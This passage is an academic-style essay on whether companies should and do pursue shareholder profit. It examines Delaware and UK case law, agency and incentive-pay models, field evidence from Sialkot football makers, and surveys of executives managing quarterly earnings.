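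In his view, it is not enough for a preference to be legal. Most deliberate lies are unethical, but a law against all of them would stifle free speech. A social media company may therefore be legally free to promote false posts that make people angry and keep them reading, even when the posts help cause violence. He does not trust customers to stop such conduct either, because they often do not know about it, and some, such as smokers, may like a brand too much to give it up. In *Maximizing shareholder welfare*, Mejia and Bonaldi (2025) extend the criticism and set out principles that they think any shareholder-centred account must meet.

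The model shows why the criticism is strong. If most shareholders have a λ of zero, they will vote for the dirty plan however much damage it does, and an executive who carries it out will serve them well. A vote can establish what shareholders want, and so what would serve them, but not that they have good reason to want it.

Mejia does not want executives to impose their own values. He agrees with Hart and Zingales that executives should defer to shareholders on questions where reasonable people disagree, such as abortion. Where nearly everyone agrees that something is wrong, such as stealing or selling tobacco to children, he wants the board to refuse to do it, after consulting employees and outsiders. But he also has the board decide which questions are open to reasonable disagreement, which gives managers back some of the discretion that Friedman, like Hart and Zingales, wanted to take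 from them.

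## What does the law count as the company's interest?

Company directors are fiduciaries: they hold power over other people's money and must use it carefully and loyally for those people's benefit. A trustee who manages an orphan's inheritance has the same kind of duty, but it is clear whom the trustee must serve. Directors manage property that legally belongs to the company, on behalf of shareholders who may disagree with one another, and their decisions also affect employees, lenders and customers who depend on the company. A judge therefore has to decide to whom the directors owed loyalty before deciding whether they were loyal.

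Under Delaware law, directors owe their duties "to the corporation and its stockholders", as Judge Laster (2024) puts it in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. That phrase could describe one beneficiary or two, and it does not mention maximising profit.

### What directors should do and what courts check

Courts rarely examine whether a business decision was good. *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (Chandler, 2010) sets out the business judgment rule, under which a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who sues has to rebut this presumption, for example by showing that most of the directors had a personal interest in the decision. Otherwise the court leaves the decision alone if any rational business purpose could explain it.

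Suppose a board pays its warehouse staff $2 an hour more than other companies do, and a shareholder sues because this costs $5 million a year. The directors only need to have had a rational basis for thinking that better pay would help the company, perhaps by keeping good workers. The judge won't calculate whether the higher pay earned back the $5 million.

Laster distinguishes the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a court applies to what they did. People who say the law requires directors to pursue profit usually mean the standard of conduct, while those who deny it often point out how little a court will review.

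### Henry Ford's dividend

The best-known American statement about the purpose of a company comes from a lawsuit over dividends. In July 1916 the Ford Motor Company held nearly $54 million in cash or its equivalent. Henry Ford, who controlled the company, had stopped paying special dividends and planned a large expansion, including a plant to smelt its own iron. John and Horace Dodge, who were minority shareholders, sued. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Payment of Dividends* (2016), the trial court ordered a dividend of $19,275,385.96 and prohibited the expansion. On appeal, the Michigan Supreme Court upheld the dividend but allowed the expansion.

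In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, Ostrander (1919) began from the rule that courts leave dividends to the board unless the directors have acted fraudulently or in bad faith, or have abused their discretion. But the court also said that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose the means to that end but may not change the end itself.

Rhee (2023) says the court "gratuitously remarked" this. The criticism is fair, because the court could have ordered the dividend under the older rule alone, on the ground that keeping so much cash from the shareholders was an abuse of discretion. The court also did not tell Ford to charge more for his cars or require the company to maximise its profit.

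Ford may have been less of a philanthropist than he sounded. In *Dodge v. Ford* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021), the legal scholar Mark Roe argues that the company had a very valuable monopoly and needed a great deal of cash to keep it. The abstract of his article of the same name adds that Ford raised wages to keep out union organisers and motivate his assembly-line workers, and that saying so in court would have damaged the brand. If Roe is right, Ford was seeking profit in the most famous case against corporate altruism.

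### Craigslist and the meaning of "Inc."

The directors in the eBay case had a better claim to be uninterested in profit. Their company, craigslist, published classified advertisements online, nearly all free, and had about 34 employees in an old Victorian house in San Francisco. It charged only for job listings in some cities and apartment listings in New York. Craig Newmark, its founder, and James Buckmaster, its chief executive, owned most of the shares. The online auction company eBay owned 28.4 per cent, acquired in 2004 in a deal that paid Newmark and Buckmaster $8 million each.

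In 2007 eBay launched a competing site, as its contract allowed. Newmark and Buckmaster, acting as directors, responded by adopting a poison pill that stopped eBay from buying more shares and made its existing stake hard to sell as a block. They also offered new shares to any shareholder who gave craigslist the first right to buy their shares. They accepted the offer themselves and eBay refused, so eBay's stake fell to 24.9 per cent. Finally, they staggered the election of directors so that eBay could no longer be sure of electing one. Chandler cancelled the pill and the share offer but let the staggered elections stand.

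The two men defended the pill as a way to protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. Because directors can misuse a pill to protect themselves, Delaware courts require them to show that they were responding reasonably to a real threat, rather than presuming good faith. Chandler found that the two men had acted to punish eBay and had made no serious attempt to prove that the culture made craigslist more valuable to its shareholders. He admired their wish to serve communities, but held that because they had chosen a for-profit form and accepted eBay's money, they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders' benefit.

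Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for more of its advertisements, and Newmark and Buckmaster could keep running it much as before. He also said that under the business judgment rule the court would not question a rational belief that charitable gifts or higher wages would eventually benefit shareholders. He added that "there would be no one to object" if the two men had been the only shareholders affected.

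In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court considered companies whose owners did agree. The family that owned the Hobby Lobby craft shops objected on religious grounds to paying for employee insurance that covered certain contraceptives. The government argued that a for-profit company could not exercise religion. Justice Samuel Alito replied for the majority that modern corporate law does not require such companies to put profit above everything else. His remark is compatible with Chandler's, though the two are often contrasted. The Supreme Court was interpreting a federal statute on religious freedom, whereas state law governs directors' duties, and no Hobby Lobby shareholder had complained about lost profit.

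### Whether directors may give up profit

Elhauge (2005), in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, imagines a timber company that could legally clear-cut its forests at a profit, although most people would think it irresponsible. The managers refuse, and would normally justify this by saying that the standing trees will be worth more later or that customers will approve. But suppose they admit that neither benefit comes close to what clear-cutting would earn. Elhauge thinks the law still allows them to refuse, and is right to do so.

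Elhauge argues that American managers have never had an enforceable duty to maximise profit. When he wrote, no state had a statute imposing one, and every state had a statute permitting unprofitable donations. Thirty states also had statutes that allowed or required managers to consider other groups' interests, in some states only during takeovers. Delaware was not among the thirty, but it has the business judgment rule, and Elhauge thinks that rule alone gives managers most of their freedom. A court enforcing a duty to maximise profit would have to know which decisions achieve it. Litigation is slow and often mistaken, so shareholders would probably earn less if judges made those decisions.

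The timing of a decision makes the judge's task harder still. Suppose workers move to a remote sawmill on the understanding that the company will not close it in the first bad year. Keeping the mill open that year loses money, but nobody would have moved there without the understanding, so a policy of honouring it may be profitable overall. A judge who looks only at the bad year will think that the managers are giving money away.

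Elhauge also argues that legal penalties cannot prevent all harmful conduct. A rule broad enough to catch every harmful act would also catch many harmless ones, so society relies on conscience and public disapproval as well. A person who owns a forest outright may have to face angry neighbours if she clears it. Someone with a few hundred shares in a timber company faces no such pressure and may not know about the forest. The company's managers do know, and people blame them if the company clears it. If the law required managers to maximise profit, they would have to ignore that blame, and the shareholder who cared least about the forest could sue to make them do so.

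Friedman worried that executives would be generous with other people's money. Elhauge answers that markets limit how much profit managers can divert, so a manager who spends some of it on protecting a forest will usually have less to spend on her own comforts. His argument holds only if the freedom to help others does not increase the total she can divert. Elhauge also acknowledges that he is assuming public opinion is right about which conduct is harmful.

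The opposing view is that directors must serve shareholders' financial interest. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, wrote in 2015 that directors "must make stockholder welfare their sole end" and may consider other interests only as a means to it. His "stockholder welfare" is narrower than the shareholder welfare that Hart and Zingales want companies to maximise, which includes shareholders' moral concerns. Strine cared about workers and the environment, but he thought that pretending directors could look after them distracted people from passing laws that would. After leaving the bench, he became more sympathetic to reforming corporate law itself, though he still agreed that directors' existing duties were to their own company's shareholders.

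Separating the standard of conduct from the standard of review resolves much of this disagreement. Elhauge is right that a court will seldom stop directors from giving up profit, but Strine's account fits better with what Delaware judges say directors should try to do. The distinction matters when directors are candid about giving up profit. A timber executive who says that sparing the trees will pay in the long run is nearly always safe. If she says instead that it will cost the shareholders money and that she is doing it anyway, she may have given a court evidence of bad faith, which Laster says could include knowingly pursuing the wrong objective.

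### The shareholder who owned everything else

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, James McRitchie sued the directors of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, for pursuing the company's profit too single-mindedly. Institutional investors owned 75 per cent of Meta's publicly traded shares, and most of them also held shares across the economy. McRitchie alleged that Meta kept people on its platforms in ways that harmed teenagers' mental health and spread misinformation about vaccines. He argued that if such harm slowed the economy, diversified investors would lose money on their other shares. Mark Zuckerberg, who controlled a majority of the votes, would not lose in the same way, because he held $67.6 billion of Meta's stock.

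McRitchie's legal argument depended on the word "stockholders". Sensible investors diversify, he said, so a duty to stockholders must be a duty to diversified investors, whose returns follow the whole economy. Directors should therefore avoid profits that cost the economy more than the company gains.

Laster dismissed the case in April 2024. He decided that even if Meta had harmed people, its directors owed their duties to its shareholders only as investors in Meta. No Delaware court had said this outright, and he inferred it from what courts had done in other disputes. He did not decide whether Meta had harmed anyone, because at that stage a judge has to assume the alleged facts are true.

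One of these involved retired executives who still owned shares in their old company. The company was about to sell part of its business in a deal worth about $700 a share. Before the sale closed, it used a contractual right to buy the retirees' shares for $162.46 each, which left $60 million more for the other shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors owed the retirees no fiduciary duty in using that right, because the right came from a contract and did not attach to shares in general.

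Takeovers supplied more evidence. If a buyer pays $20 a share above the market price, an investor with equal stakes in both companies gains on one and loses the same amount on the other. A board that served such investors would have no reason to bargain, yet Delaware judges have spent decades examining whether boards got a good price. They have also treated directors' large holdings of their own company's stock as a sign that the directors' interests match the shareholders'. Under McRitchie's theory, these holdings would be a conflict of interest.

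An investor with equal stakes in two rival airlines would lose overall if one cut its fares, gaining $10 million but costing the other $15 million. Under the ruling, the first airline's directors owe her a duty only as a shareholder of that airline. Passengers would benefit from the cut. Laster cites the legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock for the general point that companies serving diversified investors might reduce output and raise prices. McRitchie had presented his rule as a protection for the public, but running companies for the benefit of investors' portfolios may harm customers.

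Laster adds that, strictly, directors owe their duties to the corporation for the ultimate benefit of its shares, and that the people who own the shares are incidental. Shareholders, he says, entrust money to the company but not "their hopes and dreams". So in Delaware the company's interest is roughly its long-term value to an imaginary shareholder who has no other stake in what it does.

If the paper mill whose 100 shareholders all live downstream were a Delaware company, its directors would owe them a duty only as owners of shares, so the harm to their wells would not count in its own right. In practice the directors could still fit the filter, since every shareholder wants it and nobody would sue. They might also reason that the pollution would eventually hurt the mill. Laster insists that directors may consider harm to outsiders for that sort of reason, and says that a company that becomes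 a pariah will not create lasting value.

The duty concerns long-term value, not today's share price, and a board may reject a takeover bid above the market price if it honestly and reasonably thinks the company is worth more. Directors also have no duty to keep the company alive for its own sake. In an example Laster quotes, the directors of a company that made horse-and-buggy whips would have acted loyally by selling the company before cars became common.

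The company's interest does differ from its shareholders' financial interest in one respect. Suppose a company would save $3 million by dumping waste illegally and expects a fine of $1 million. Some scholars of law and economics have argued that managers may, or even should, break a regulatory law when the profit exceeds the penalty. Laster rejects this view. A director who knowingly breaks the law for profit is disloyal to the company, even if the shareholders end up $2 million richer.

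He leaves other externalities to regulators, partly because a company that disliked strict rules in Delaware could move to another state. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) emphasises that directors keep their discretion. They do not have to serve diversified investors, but the business judgment rule would protect many decisions that happen to do so.

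### When a company may be unable to pay its debts

Shareholders have a special position largely because they have a claim to what is left after creditors are paid, and that claim weakens as a company runs out of money. Laster gives the example of a company that is worth $100 and owes $70, which leaves $30 for its shareholders. If its value falls to $60, nothing is left for them and some creditors will not be paid in full.

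Suppose the company can then take a gamble with one chance in four of raising its value to $110 and three chances in four of reducing it to $20. The shareholders would receive $40 if the gamble succeeded and lose nothing if it failed, so it is worth $10 to them on average. The creditors, who could have had $60, would receive $32.50 on average. The gamble lowers the company's expected value from $60 to $42.50, yet shareholders who care only about money would vote for it.

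In *Gheewalla* (2007), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of a solvent company must act in its interests for the benefit of its shareholders, even when it is close to insolvency. Once the company is insolvent, creditors may sue on its behalf, but the directors still owe no duties to the creditors themselves.

British law gives creditors' interests a larger place. Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 makes directors' duty to promote the company's success subject to any rule that protects creditors. Directors must act in the way they believe, in good faith, is most likely to promote that success for the benefit of the company's "members as a whole". The Act uses "members" to mean shareholders, not employees or managers. The section does not mention maximum profit. Directors must also have regard to employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment as part of promoting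 the company's success for its shareholders.

The UK Supreme Court explained that rule in *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA and others* (2022). In May 2009 a company called AWA paid a dividend of €135 million to Sequana, its only shareholder. AWA was solvent, but it had pollution-related liabilities of uncertain size, and almost ten years later it went into insolvent administration. BTI, which had acquired AWA's legal claims, argued that the directors should have considered the creditors' interests before paying the dividend.

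BTI lost because in 2009 AWA was not insolvent or close to it, and insolvency was not probable. A real risk of later insolvency was not enough. But the judges agreed that a company's interests include those of its creditors as a group once it is insolvent or nearly so, or will probably have to enter liquidation or administration without enough to pay its debts. Directors must then balance creditors' interests against shareholders', giving creditors more weight as the company's difficulties grow. Once an insolvent liquidation or administration is inevitable, the creditors' interests become paramount.

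Shareholders cannot approve a breach of this duty, even unanimously. So when the duty applies, even a company with one shareholder has interests that differ from that shareholder's. The directors owe the duty to the company, not directly to the creditors. But the interests the judges described all belong to people with a claim on the company's assets, so the judges did not need to suppose that the company had a good of its own.

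### Companies that choose a different duty

Delaware amended its corporation statute in March 2025, mainly changing the rules on deals in which directors or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest and on shareholders' access to company records. The amendments did not redirect directors' duties towards diversified investors or the public.

Founders who want a different duty can write one into the company's charter. Laster suggests several clauses, including one under which directors would owe their duties for the benefit of stockholders "as diversified investors". This option is useful for a new company, but at Meta the other shareholders could not have adopted such a clause without Zuckerberg, who controlled the vote.

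A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors have a legal duty to consider more than its shareholders' money. Delaware's version, the public benefit corporation, names one or more public benefits in its charter. Its directors must balance those benefits, the shareholders' financial interests, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The statute does not set how much weight each gets. If a pollution filter would cost shareholders $10 million and spare the neighbours $8 million of harm, directors could probably defend either decision. The neighbours could not sue to enforce the directors' duty, because only shareholders can.

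Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation in 2013, three years after the craigslist decision. As directors of one, Newmark and Buckmaster could have openly defended free advertisements as a service to the public. They would still have had trouble defending a poison pill that Chandler found they had adopted to punish eBay.

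## Do managers and employees have reason to pursue the company's profit?

A director has a legal duty to the shareholders, but courts rarely examine how well she performs it. She may or may not have other reasons to raise their profit, and the same is true of the employees below her. A company can have profit as its official aim even if nobody who works there cares much about it.

### Owners without control

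In *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means distinguish having an interest in a business, having power over it, and acting on its behalf. A farmer who works her own land does all three. The owner of a nineteenth-century factory kept the interest and the power but hired managers to act on its behalf. In a large modern corporation, the shareholders keep only the interest. Power has passed to a small controlling group, often the management itself.

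Berle and Means ask what would happen if the group controlling a company cared only about money. Suppose its members own 60 per cent of the shares and make $1 million by selling the company a property at an inflated price. They lose $600,000 as shareholders, for a net gain of $400,000. The other shareholders bear the rest of the loss. If the group owned only 1 per cent, its net gain would be $990,000. So the more closely managers resemble the self-interested people of economic theory, the less reason they have to maximise the company's profit, unless something else makes their own wealth depend on it.

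Other motives could help or hurt the shareholders. Managers who take pride in their work may make the product better, or treat workers better, than is profitable. Managers who want prestige may pursue profit keenly, because other people in business judge them by it. Berle and Means mention these possibilities but do not develop them.

Their account does not fit every company; Henry Ford controlled Ford, for example, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, review the historical research and conclude that ownership patterns in American public companies vary, but that the separation of ownership from control is still a suitable starting point.

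### What it costs to rely on someone else

Jensen and Meckling turned this worry into a theory. They define an agency relationship as one in which a person (the principal) engages another (the agent) to do something for her and leaves some of the decisions to him. The principal may spend money on watching the agent, for example through audits and budgets, and the agent may spend money on guaranteeing his own good behaviour. Some gap will usually remain between what he does and what would be best for her, and Jensen and Meckling call the value of this gap the residual loss. Agency costs are the sum of the principal's spending, the agent's spending and the residual loss.

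Suppose a founder owns her whole company. A dollar spent on a thicker office carpet costs her a dollar, so she buys the carpet only if it is worth that much to her. If she sells 5 per cent of the shares, the same dollar costs her 95 cents, and if she sells 90 per cent, it costs her 10 cents. Jensen and Meckling suspect the bigger problem is that, as her stake falls, she also has less reason to take the trouble to find new ventures or learn about new technology.

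When an owner-manager sells shares in her company, buyers pay less if they expect her to run it less profitably afterwards. Suppose the company would be worth $10 million if she kept running it as a sole owner would, but buyers expect its value to fall to $9 million once she has sold half. They will pay $4.5 million for their half instead of $5 million. Her remaining half is also worth $4.5 million, so she bears the whole $1 million loss, though she gets some enjoyment from what she spends it on. She therefore has a reason to accept an outside auditor before she sells. Jensen and Meckling conclude that a manager's failure to maximise the company's value can be efficient, since preventing it might cost more than it would save. The argument is less reassuring about a manager whom the board hires later, because he has sold no shares and bears the loss only if his pay is lower as a result.

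Jensen and Meckling analysed only top managers and investors, but they noted that the same problem arises at every level of an organisation.

### How much effort the owners will pay for

A standard economic model shows how far pay can solve the problem. An employee's output is e + ε, where e is her effort and ε is luck, which averages zero and has variance σ². Her effort is as bad for her as losing e²/2 in pay, so each extra bit is harder than the last. The owners can see her output but not her effort. They pay her a fixed sum a plus a share b of the output.

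On average, she earns a + be. A little more effort brings her b for each unit and costs her e, so she stops where

e = b.

If she receives 30 per cent of the output, she chooses an effort of 0.3. On a flat salary she chooses an effort of zero, which here means the least she can do without losing her job.

Output minus the cost of effort is e − e²/2, which is greatest when e = 1. The owners could get this much effort by setting b at 1 and charging her a fixed fee, as someone might rent a taxi to a driver who keeps all the fares. But then she would bear all the luck, good and bad. Suppose that uncertain pay with variance V is worth rV/2 less to her than its average, where r measures her aversion to risk. The variance of her pay is b²σ², so the risk costs her rσ²b²/2. She will not take the job unless her pay makes up for both the effort and the risk, so the owners end up paying for both. They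 do best by choosing the b that maximises

b − b²/2 − rσ²b²/2.

Setting the derivative, 1 − b − rσ²b, equal to zero gives

b = 1/(1 + rσ²).

If she did not mind risk, r would be zero and the best share would be 1. If rσ² = 1, the best share is one half. The table shows this second case, with one unit equal to $100,000, and assumes she will accept any job that leaves her no worse off than having no job.

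| Her share of output | Average output | Cost of her effort | Cost of her risk | Left for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 25% | $25,000 | $3,125 | $3,125 | $18,750 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $12,500 | $12,500 | $25,000 |
| 75% | $75,000 | $28,125 | $28,125 | $18,750 |
| 100% | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |

The owners accept half the effort that would maximise output net of effort cost, because getting the other half would cost them their whole profit. Given what they can observe, this maximises their profit, even though the employee is not trying to maximise it and they do not want to pay her enough to make her do so.

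The model leaves out the fact that supervisors can often partly observe how hard employees work, and can promote or dismiss them. It also assumes that the employee cares only about money, risk and ease. But it shows why a few shares in a large company are a weak incentive. An employee who owns 0.01 per cent of the company receives one cent of every $100 she adds to its profit.

### Jobs with more than one task

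Most jobs involve several tasks, and some are easier to measure than others. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong incentives can lead a worker to concentrate on the rewarded task and neglect others, as Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) summarise in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*. One such incentive is a piece rate, which pays a worker for each item she produces.

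Suppose a lift technician can spend an hour on either a repair, worth $50 to her company, or a careful safety inspection, worth $100. Repairs are easy to count, but nobody can tell a careful inspection from a careless one. On a salary, she works eight hours, doing six repairs and spending two hours on inspections, which is worth $500 to the company. The company then offers her $10 a repair. She works an extra hour and does nine repairs, worth $450, and the company owes her $90 on top of her salary. The company is now $140 worse off, even though she is working harder.

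Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure, the best contract may attach little or no reward to the tasks that are easy to measure. This works only if people on a salary will do a reasonable amount of everything without a reward for each part, as they assumed. If so, shareholders who want nothing but profit may still prefer employees whose pay hardly depends on it. (Owners may also reward managers for something other than profit to gain an edge over rivals.)

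### The football makers of Sialkot

Atkin and colleagues saw a conflict of this kind in Sialkot, a city in Pakistan that produces about 30 million footballs a year. Workers called cutters press metal dies into sheets of artificial leather to cut out the panels. A standard ball needs 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons. The researchers had invented a die that cut more pentagons from each sheet. They estimated that it would reduce a company's total costs by about 1 per cent, in an industry where profit margins averaged about 8 per cent. The median company could recover the cost of switching in 43 days.

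In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 companies, chosen at random. They gave 18 others $300 in cash and 79 others nothing. By August 2013 only five of the 35 had used the die to make more than 1,000 balls. One of the companies that had received nothing had also done so, after buying its own dies.

When the researchers asked the other companies with free dies why they had not used them, the most common answer was that employees resisted. More than nine in ten companies paid purely by the piece. The new die slowed the cutters down, at least at first, so they would earn less for an hour's work while the owner kept the savings on leather. Some cutters misled the owners about how well the die worked. The company that had bought 40 of the dies for itself paid a monthly salary and a performance bonus.

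The researchers then ran a second experiment with the 31 of the original 35 companies still in business. They reminded all of them about the die and offered another demonstration. At 15 of them, picked at random, they also explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered one cutter and one printer a bonus of about a month's pay ($150 and $120) for showing the owner that they could use the die well. In each group, 13 companies had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 in the bonus group had adopted it. None of the 13 in the other group had, though one did in the following six months.

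The numbers are small, but the effect held up in statistical tests designed for small samples. Atkin and colleagues argue against two other explanations, that the bonus only helped with the cost of switching and that it only drew the owners' attention to the die. The second is harder to rule out, because only the owners in the bonus group heard about the conflict of interest. But if hearing about it changed what they did, the conflict was presumably real.

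The cutters were paid by the piece, so they had good reason to resist. It is harder to explain why the owners did not change the pay, since the median company's costs would have fallen by 0.82 per cent even if it had paid cutters for twice as much time on the pentagons. Some owners may not have thought of it. Atkin and colleagues think it more likely that owners knew they could reward cutters for adopting better methods, but saw little point because better methods were rarely invented. Changing a customary piece rate might also have caused resentment or led to further demands.

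The owners also had good reason to listen to their cutters. Owners and cutters both want faster dies and have no use for useless ones, so a cutter's advice is usually worth having. It misleads only when a die saves leather but takes more time. Dispersed shareholders did not cause the problem, since the median company in the first survey had about 18 employees.

### Executives and quarterly targets

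Executives have much more control over a company's results than cutters do, and their pay often depends on its share price. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. They found that 78 per cent would give up economic value to keep reported earnings smooth. In a 2005 version, they report that most would avoid starting a profitable project if it meant missing analysts' earnings forecast for the quarter.

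Manipulating the accounts would do less damage than cancelling good projects. But *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, quotes the researchers as surprised that executives admitted to changing what the company did instead of adjusting the accounts. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006), in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, conclude that companies destroy more value by trying to hit earnings targets than investors lost in the high-profile frauds of the period.

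Ignorance is unlikely to explain why executives do not maximise long-run value. *Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 169 chief financial officers of public companies, who thought that good earnings should above all be sustainable and should be backed by actual cash. The executives in the earlier survey worried that the stock market reacts severely when a company misses its target. They may have been protecting their own jobs and bonuses, or protecting shareholders who planned to sell soon. The earlier survey is therefore better evidence that executives do not maximise long-run value than that they are selfish.

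The practice seems to have continued. *CFOs risk growth for short-term targets* (The CFO, 2023) reports a survey by the consultancy EY of 1,000 senior finance leaders, half of whom were diverting money from long-term priorities to meet short-term targets. They were not necessarily destroying value, because some long-term plans deserve to lose their funding.

### Following instructions for a wage

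Most companies would barely function if people worked only as hard as their share of the output justified. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon offered a different account of why people work harder than that. In a 1951 paper on the employment relationship, he contrasted hiring someone with buying goods. A buyer of steel specifies in advance what she will get, whereas an employee agrees, for a wage, to let the employer decide later what she will do, within certain limits. She does not much mind which task she does within those limits, so the wage is enough to secure her agreement.

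Simon also thought that employees accept the employer's premises, meaning the aims and facts they are to reason from. A purchasing clerk told to find the cheapest steel that meets a standard may use great skill to find it, but she does not keep questioning whether the company should want cheap steel. Her work raises the company's profit, and she has a reason to do it, but profit need not be her aim. If her manager asked her to forge a safety certificate, the request would fall outside the range of orders she had accepted, and her wage would give her no reason to obey.

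Companies need more than obedience, however. Workers in a dispute can bring a workplace almost to a halt by following every rule to the letter and doing nothing more. In a 1991 article, "Organizations and Markets", Simon argued that companies depend on employees who take the initiative, and that rewards and supervision cannot fully explain why so many do. He thought it was in large part because people come to identify with their organisations.

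### Identifying with the company

George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton built identification with an organisation into economic models in the 2000s. An employee who sees herself as an insider has an idea of how an insider should work, and she feels worse if she falls short of it. An outsider lacks this motive, so the employer has to offer her larger rewards for good results. One of their examples is West Point, the American military academy, which works hard to change how cadets think of themselves.

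Suppose the employee in the pay model values each dollar of output at 30 cents for its own sake, on top of her share. Her effort is then e = b + 0.3, where b is her share. With a 20 per cent share she works as hard as she previously did with 50 per cent, and the cost of the risk she bears falls from $12,500 to $2,000.

Shareholders therefore have reason to want loyal employees, but employees can be loyal to a company without being committed to its profit. An engineer who identifies with an aircraft maker may be devoted to building good aircraft and oppose a cost cut that would please the shareholders. Employees may also identify with their profession, their department or the people on their shift. Akerlof and Kranton recognised that close supervision can make workers see management as an opponent, in which case they may agree among themselves not to work too hard.

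An employee who identifies with her company may ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" Philosophers and economists call this team reasoning. Her answer will depend on whom she counts as "we". If she includes her colleagues but not the shareholders, she could reasonably think that closing her plant is bad for the company even if it raises the share price.

### Why an employee would tie herself to one company

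Some of the most valuable things employees do are useful to only one employer. Suppose a technician could master her company's unusual machinery by studying in the evenings. This would take $30,000 worth of her time and raise the company's profit by $100,000. Once she has done this, a manager acting only for the shareholders has no need to give her a raise, because the skill is worthless to any other employer. If she expects this, she will not learn it, and she and the shareholders will together miss out on a net gain of $70,000.

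Blair and Stout (1999) argue in *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* that problems like this explain public corporations better than the agency problem does. They say that executives, ordinary employees, creditors and sometimes the local community all make investments in a company that they cannot easily undo, and nobody can tell how much each contributed to the result. If these contributors fix their shares in advance, they will slack. In the pay model, for example, ten people with equal shares would each receive a tenth of what they added, and so choose a tenth of the best effort. If the contributors decide the shares afterwards, they will waste time and money fighting over them.

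Blair and Stout's solution is for everyone, including the shareholders, to give up control to the corporation itself. A board of directors that no single group controls heads the corporation, settles disputes and divides the gains. They call this a mediating hierarchy. The technician then has a reason to learn the machinery if she trusts the board to make sure she benefits from it. Her reason concerns the success of the whole enterprise and her part in it, and it would disappear if she thought the board worked only for the shareholders.

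Other scholars, such as Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, accept that employees make investments of this kind but think they can protect themselves by contract. A contract may protect an employee's pension, but it seems less likely to protect the technician, because nobody could specify in advance everything she should learn or prove in court what it was worth.

A better objection is that only shareholders normally elect the board, and Delaware judges say that it owes its duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Blair and Stout reply that directors have very wide freedom in practice, which is hard to explain if the law is meant to keep them faithful to shareholders. They do not want employees to control directors either. But they concede that this freedom may make agency costs worse, and their theory depends on directors using it fairly. An employee whose pay was frozen while the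 board doubled the chief executive's has reason to doubt that they will.

### Selfless towards shareholders and ruthless towards everyone else

A manager who did exactly what the theory of shareholder value asks would be an unusual person. Greenwood (2004), in *Enronitis*, complains that corporate law requires managers to be "selfless servants and selfish masters". They must treat employees, customers and neighbours as tools for raising profit, yet set their own interests aside for the sake of the shares and keep none of the gains. Greenwood calls this role "deeply unstable" and expects managers to escape it, either by exploiting the shareholders too or by persuading themselves that they are underpaid.

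Greenwood named the article after Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its top managers had grown rich while misleading its investors. The usual diagnosis was that they had cared too little about shareholders. Greenwood sees much truth in this, but thinks that strengthening the pursuit of profit will also produce more such managers. He cites an official count of 845 listed American companies, nearly 10 per cent of the total, that corrected misleading accounts between January 1997 and June 2002. The problem therefore went well beyond Enron, but the count does not establish that an excessive focus on shareholders caused it. Weak auditing, or share options that paid out on a brief rise in the share price, could have had the same result.

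It is also not clear that the role is psychologically impossible. Lawyers are often loyal to clients and merciless to opponents for a whole career without stealing from the clients. Agency theorists try to arrange pay so that managers serve shareholders by pursuing their own interests, which does not require managers to be selfless.

That reply raises a difficulty, which Rollert describes in his Chicago Booth essay. People who run companies they own do not usually maximise profit, because they also care about their friends, their leisure and what the neighbours think. Incentive pay therefore has to offer a manager so much money that she sets such concerns aside, rather than merely make her act as an ordinary owner would. There is some evidence that hired managers do behave differently from owners. IESE's *Not Just Money* describes research by Brian McCann and Govert Vroom, who found that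 professionally managed businesses competed in ways more closely geared to profit than owner-managed ones did, the opposite of what simple agency theory would predict.

If large rewards make a manager care mainly about money, she has a reason to serve the shareholders only to the extent that doing so raises her pay. When she can increase her bonus by dropping a good project or hiding a loss, no other motive will stop her. A manager with some professional pride or ordinary honesty is safer for shareholders, but she is also more likely to object when profit requires her to mistreat someone else.

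Solving the agency problem would not protect people outside the company. If the owners of a polluting factory cared only about money, a perfectly loyal manager would release as much waste as the law allowed. In *Hidden Fallacies in the Agency Theory of the Corporation*, Hill (2024) argues that agency theorists focus so heavily on managers' disloyalty to shareholders that they risk overlooking corporate power and the harm companies do to others.

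Defenders of the role usually answer that it is the government's job to protect outsiders. Greenwood retells a story in which Jeffrey Skilling, later Enron's chief executive, was asked as a business student what he would do if his company's product might kill its customers. Skilling said he would keep selling it, because "It's the government's job to step in if a product is dangerous." This resembles the lawyer's defence that the other side has a lawyer too. But lawyers may not choose or pay their opponent's lawyer, whereas Enron spent more than $3 million on outside lobbyists, partly to influence the regulators Skilling's answer relied on.

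## Can sensible individual choices add up to conduct that no member wants?

Ten technicians work in a company's boiler-repair depot. Each can skip the final test on the boilers she repairs, saving time worth $500 a month to her. Untested boilers break down more often, and the breakdowns reduce a bonus that all ten share, so each technician who skips the test costs each of the ten $100 a month. A technician who skips it is therefore $400 a month better off, whatever the other nine do.

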